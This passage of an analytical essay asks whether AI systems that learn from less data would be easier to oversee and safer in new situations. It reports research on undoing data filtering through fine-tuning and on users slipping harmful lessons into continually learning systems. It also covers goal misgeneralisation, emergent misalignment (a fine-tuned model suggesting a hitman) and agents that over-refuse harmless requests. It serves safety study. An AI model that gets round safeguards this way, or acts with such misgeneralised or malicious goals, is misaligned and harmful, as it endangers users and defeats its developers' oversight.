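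Ordinary progress causes a similar problem more slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ after about two years at the slow rate, or after seven months at the fast one. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would catch more and more harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the existing EU threshold by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

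Barnett describes a stricter system in which governments would ban training above a set amount of computation and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. This system would fail if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Even if training stays expensive, such a model might run on a few chips once trained. The LessWrong post therefore expresses much less confidence in controlling the use of models than in controlling their training, although it also expresses doubt that a model on a gaming card could improve itself much further.

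### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a pretraining corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models learned much less about the subject but performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then tried to undo the safeguard by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, for example in search results.

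Filtering probably works best when a task depends on specific facts that appear in few other places. It would probably reduce hacking skills less, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the product.

Filtering would probably be a weaker safeguard if models needed few examples to learn. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of the 100,000 documents on a dangerous subject in a corpus. A model that needs 10,000 documents to learn the subject couldn't learn it from the 1,000 that remain, but a model that needs 100 could. Restoring the filtered knowledge afterwards would also be easier. The 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment are more than Patel's estimate of all the words a person takes in by adulthood, and a person can learn a technical subject from a few textbooks.

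A system that keeps learning after release gives people another way around the filter. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a company offering fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset, whereas a malicious user could teach a continually learning system one harmless-looking example at a time. The company could also filter what the system learns from users, which would be easier if the system stored those lessons as text. This second filter doesn't help with open models, because anyone with the weights can remove it.

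A smaller corpus would be much easier to check. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over a million years to read 33 trillion words. Reading 200 million words would take under seven years, so a team of ten could do it in about eight months. Developers now have to trust automatic filters that no one can check completely. If a child's amount of text were enough to train a useful model, people could know exactly what was in its training data. Removing documents would work best for withholding knowledge that the model can't infer from other material, and only if nobody gave it those documents later.

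### Making human judgement go further

Careful human judgement is scarce, so a system that learns more from each judgement could be easier to steer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of making a system respect goals that are impractical for people to check often during training. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone, and it can't ask its owner about every object.

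Christiano, Leike and colleagues reduced the number of judgements in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. A network learned to predict a reward for each moment, and R is the total it predicted for a clip. The method assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability:

$$P = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

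If A's predicted total is 2 points higher than B's, the person should choose A about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusted the predictions to match people's choices, and the system then practised using the predicted rewards, so people judged less than 1 percent of its behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Training on the predicted reward could also teach the system the wrong behaviour. When the researchers stopped collecting judgements early, one system learned to avoid losing points in the game Pong but not to score, which made the rallies very long. People had to keep judging the system's behaviour as it changed.

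Most tasks that matter now take longer to judge than a backflip. Suppose 50 experts have 2,000 hours each to review an AI system's medical advice. If the system needs a million judgements, they can spend six minutes on each. If it needs 10,000, they can spend ten hours on each, enough to read the relevant studies and have colleagues check the answer. Experts could also judge separate steps of a task, whereas Forethought notes that in current reinforcement learning a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets any reward.

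Faster learning could also shorten the time needed to fix a fault. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could quickly retrain a system that misbehaved in an unfamiliar situation, rather than patch its instructions. It also describes a possible routine, based on work by Jackson and colleagues (2026), in which a model that learns from use gets a little training in good character each day before people use it again. But it isn't clear that a system good at learning skills would be equally good at learning to behave well.

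Notes about refusing harmful requests made Zhao and colleagues' agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests. A few examples were enough to change the agents' behaviour without teaching them to tell the two kinds of request apart. How well a system applies a lesson to new cases matters as much as how many examples it needs.

Each reviewer mistake also matters more when a system learns from fewer judgements. If reviewers are wrong 10 percent of the time, a system that learns from one judgement has a 10 percent chance of learning the wrong lesson. Using the majority of three independent judgements cuts this to 2.8 percent. Experts would have time for such checks if the system needed few judgements, but the checks would only help if developers controlled who could teach it, since a malicious user could otherwise teach it just as quickly.

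### Which routes favour safety

| Route | How efficient learning could shorten the oversight window | How it could lengthen the window, or what would limit the harm | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from data collection | A company needs no large, visible dataset | Early versions may still need a visible data centre | Worse |
| Testing before release | A few experiences change the tested system | Developers update offline and test every version | Worse, unless developers control updates |
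| Compute thresholds | Training needs less computation, or the learning happens after release | Repeated and synthetic data still count towards the total | Little change with known methods; much worse if training becomes cheap |
| Withholding knowledge | A few missed or newly supplied documents are enough | People can read the whole training corpus | Worse for open models; possibly better for closed ones |
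| Human feedback | One bad lesson does more damage | Experts judge more carefully and developers fix faults sooner | Better, if developers control who teaches the system |

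## Would systems that learn from less data be safer in new situations?

Correcting a system quickly makes it safer only if the system applies the correction properly in situations its developers never showed it. Performance in such situations is called generalisation, and both it and sample efficiency depend on the learner's prior. Many rules usually fit the same data, and the prior determines which one the learner picks.

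### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a program learns to sort parcels onto two conveyor belts. In training, every parcel that goes left is fragile and happens to be red, while every parcel that goes right is sturdy and blue. The rules "fragile parcels go left" and "red parcels go left" both fit every example. If a fragile blue parcel arrives after training, it would go left under the first rule but right under the second.

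A prior saves data by excluding rules in advance. If the program starts with 1,024 possible rules and each example eliminates half of those left, it needs ten examples to get down to one. If its prior leaves only eight, it needs three. But no number of fragile red parcels can separate the fragility rule (F) from the colour rule (C), as Bayes' rule makes clear:

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{data})}{P(C \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(F)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid F)}{P(\text{data} \mid C)}$$

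The last fraction is 1, because both rules predict the training examples equally well. A program that starts out giving the colour rule nine times the probability of the other rule will still do so after a million such parcels, but one correctly labelled fragile blue parcel would show which rule is right.

A prior can therefore speed up learning and still lead to the wrong rule. A prior helps children form questions with the hierarchical rule after hearing few sentences that require it. But five-year-olds also expect shape to define a category, and that prior makes it harder for them to learn a category defined by size.

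### The hope that better learners would learn values better

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, since developers train models on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He said that another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career.

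Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a strong prior for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and that it makes them quicker and more reliable.

Sutskever then connects this to safety. A system's ability to learn what people value is fragile, and so is its ability to pursue those values once learned. He suggests that both weaknesses may be examples of unreliable generalisation, in which case a better learner would help with both. He poses this as a question and says nobody can yet tell what much better generalisation would lead to. He also warns that people might dislike the results if an extremely powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim.

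### Networks that judge similarity as people do

Image networks provide some evidence for the hopeful view. Researchers can check whether a network produces similar lists of numbers for pictures that people judge to be similar. They call this match representational alignment, which is narrower than alignment with human values.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how much data a good match should save. They imagined a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat than a chair?" If the student and teacher disagree about a share ε of such comparisons, the number of answers the student needs is multiplied by at least:

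$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

At 10 percent disagreement the student needs 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement, and at 30 percent it needs 8.4 times as many. At 50 percent the student can learn nothing from the answers. Above 50 percent the number needed falls again, because a student who knows that the teacher's answers are usually reversed can flip them back.

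Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The models learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. The five most human-like models did far better than the five nearest the average, whatever the number of examples. The five least human-like models performed better than the average group but worse than the most human-like, as the theory predicts. The table shows a similar pattern for pictures unlike those the models had trained on.

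| Percentage of pictures named correctly | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen because they fool networks | 60 | 10 | 31 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62 | 39 | 51 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48 | 27 | 38 |

Groups of five models can differ in many other ways. Across all 491 models, after controlling for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations for these three tests were between 0.17 and 0.24. The match with people therefore explained at most 6 percent of the variation, compared with about 20 percent for learning from one example. The correlations also test the theory only loosely, because they measured each model's distance from the average model, whereas the theory concerns distance from 50 percent disagreement.

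A stronger test is to make a network more human-like and see whether it improves. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this using a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They first adjusted a large model, the teacher, until it imitated people's choices and their uncertainty about them. They then used the teacher to label a huge number of new sets of three pictures, and fine-tuned other networks to give similar answers while keeping their weights close to their original values.

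Before this training, one network represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it grouped lizards with other animals. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the retrained networks were better at learning categories from a single labelled picture. Accuracy on the photographs that fool networks rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

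These networks had already trained on large sets of images, so the method saves data only on the next task. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgements contain flaws and may vary between cultures. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that human-like representations may not help in fields such as protein folding, where people's intuitions are poor.

Google DeepMind (2025) called the work a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems when it announced the version published in Nature. That seems fair as a claim about recognition. A cleaning robot told to throw away only sweet wrappers can't obey if it can't tell a wrapper from a phone, but being able to tell them apart doesn't ensure that it will obey.

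### When skills carry over and goals do not

A system can remain competent in a new situation but use its skills for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

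When the researchers moved the coin, the program still dodged enemies skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the program had learned to go right. The reward was correct, so the failure didn't come from a misspecified goal.

In another experiment, a program learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is obviously wrong. A third program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless.

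Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes like these when the substitutes are simpler than the intended goal or bring more frequent rewards. They consider this more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a program that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that forgets how to jump, which can only have accidents.

The program became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to learn to find it anywhere in a level. In both cases the developers already knew which two rules they needed to separate.

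Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Ordinary training maximises average reward. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000, a program that always goes right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training may never correct this behaviour. Their method uses regret, the difference between the reward a program gets in a level and the most it could have got there. A second program searches for levels with high regret, including those where the coin has moved, and the first program trains on them.

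A program whose worst regret is small provably can't fail badly in any level the search covers. In experiments, methods of this kind were more reliable than random variation but still sometimes produced programs with the wrong goal. The proof assumes that developers can create the relevant situations and reward the right behaviour in them, which is much easier in a maze than in a hospital.

Learning from less data could help or hurt here. A program that could work out from a single unusual level that the coin mattered would do better than current programs. But it might also master the game before it met an unusual level. If one level in 1,000 is unusual, a program that becomes competent after 100 levels has a 9.5 percent chance of having seen an unusual one, while a program that needs 10,000 levels will have seen about ten.

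A fast learner would therefore need some way to notice that its data fit two different rules. Ensembles like those of Kim and colleagues might provide one, because networks trained separately on the same text may pick up different features of it. If some members of an ensemble learned "fragile" and others learned "red", their disagreement over a blue parcel would be a signal to ask a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite related work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on programs that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to consult an expert.

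### How a narrow bad lesson spreads

Language models can also generalise too broadly from a modest amount of bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone unhappy with her husband.

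On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, compared with none before fine-tuning. On 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was 6 percent. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. It hardly appeared when the training code was secure, or when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The class examples contained the same insecure code, so the apparent intention behind it must have mattered.

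One explanation is that the model infers what sort of author would write such answers. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a malicious author, and a malicious author is twice as likely as an honest one to include each unexplained flaw. After ten examples, the odds are about even. If the user asked for the flaw, an honest author is as likely to include it as a malicious one, so the odds don't change. On this account, the spread results from a reasonable inference, which a more efficient learner would make from fewer examples.

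The rival explanation is that the spread is a by-product of training, because some weight changes that help with insecure code also affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested both explanations on one model with 14 billion parameters. It found a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that seemed to represent the kind of character the model was imitating. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4 percent. Removing the same pattern from the weight updates made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the by-product explanation.

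Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Both results suggest that the model's prior determines how broadly it generalizes from fine-tuning. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested and notes that its measured rate depends on the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as harmful.

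Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. More capable models seem to be more susceptible to it. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models and a rate of about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so this is some evidence that efficient learners generalize bad lessons more broadly, though larger models also differ in other ways.

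Schreiber and Goldstein's results also suggest that stopping training early could help. In one run, one of the two models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93 percent of the task after about 1,000 examples and was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. The harmful answers emerged during training on the remaining 4,400 examples. Of seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it in five while preserving at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would work, because the model they followed kept getting better at the task after its harmful answers began to increase. The right time to stop probably varies between models, and a system that keeps learning after release has no obvious stopping point.

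*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to find that a few good examples could reverse the damage, but most of the rapid recovery came from differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make a model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They conclude that the effect is more brittle than earlier reports implied. When superficial features of the data can change a model's behaviour, that behaviour is easy for a developer to repair but also easy to spoil.

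### What current systems do in unfamiliar situations

The best models now learn unfamiliar games very well. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of 135 new environments that resemble simple video games. A model has to explore each environment, work out how it behaves and what the goal is, and plan a way to reach that goal. The table combines figures from ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, The Decoder, and two pages by the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*). Human performance is the 100 percent baseline.

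| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 100 |

The top score rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in about eight months. The two results for GPT-6 Astra show that a good part of what had looked like slow learning was forgetting. In one setting, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the software also preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and the model scored 37 points higher at a lower cost.

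The models learn these games in context, after an enormous amount of pretraining, so the gap in total data remains. The ability is also far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 percent on the previous version of the benchmark, which had no interactive games, and 2.55 percent on this one. The games also only partly test whether a model pursues the right goal. A model that pursues the wrong goal doesn't win, so it can discover its mistake and try something else, whereas the program in CoinRun got no such signal in training.

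A model can also answer a question correctly once and then fail on another try or a slightly different version. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 86 percent. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

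The worst result matters more for safety. The questions came from known failures, so the 14 percent isn't an error rate for everyday use. Still, variants of easy questions are among the mildest new situations a system could face. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Children reliably recognise distorted pictures from age four, so a more human-like prior might help here too.

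Waymo's cars show the same contrast on real roads. In Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company reports that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Yet on 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and the cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

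Waymo made the comparison with human drivers itself, but the difference is large and based on a great many miles of driving. Training on vast amounts of data can evidently make a system much safer than people on average, yet the system can still mishandle a rare situation. A teenager with 20 hours of practice would probably crash more often than a Waymo car, but would know what a line of patrol cars across the road meant.

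### A prior about the world or about people

Much of the research on sample efficiency aims to give systems a better prior about the world, such as how objects move or how sentences fit together. This would help a car recognise a construction closure. But the car that tried to get around the patrol cars could apparently detect them and plan a path past them. As far as an outsider can judge, it did not understand why they were there. Likewise, knowing more about jumping and enemies would have made the CoinRun program better at reaching the wrong place.

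To choose between rules that fit the data equally well, a system needs a prior about what people want. A person who sees a game with a shiny coin in every level guesses that the designer meant players to collect it. Systems can make some inferences of this kind from very little data, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program did after watching eight clips of moving shapes. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum wants to build machines that start with basic models of the world and learn through interaction. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he calls similar results very simple first steps.

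A system needs a prior about the world as well as one about people. A car that knew drivers must stay out of closures would still enter one if it mistook the cones for litter. Better knowledge of the world prevents accidents and makes the system more capable, whatever its goals are, while better knowledge of what people want could guide how it uses that capability.

Even both together are not enough, because a system can know what people want without acting on it. Its estimate of what people want also has to determine what it does. Emergent misalignment is a warning, since models that have read a great deal about people can imitate malicious people as well as kind ones.

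Humans are some evidence that this is possible. Sutskever observes that nearly everyone, including people with serious mental conditions, cares about their standing with others. Evolution built in this concern even though no sense organ detects social standing, and he knows of no good explanation of how. The mechanism can't rely on fixed locations in the brain, an idea he once considered, because children who have lost half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Developers can't copy the mechanism until someone works out what it is.

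Researchers can still study the question on a small scale. They could train several learners on the same CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, and give some a prior about objects, some a prior about what game designers usually want, and some both. They would then move the coin and compare learners that had played the original levels equally well. If the learners with a better prior about objects needed fewer levels but ran past the coin just as often, greater sample efficiency alone would not have made them safer.
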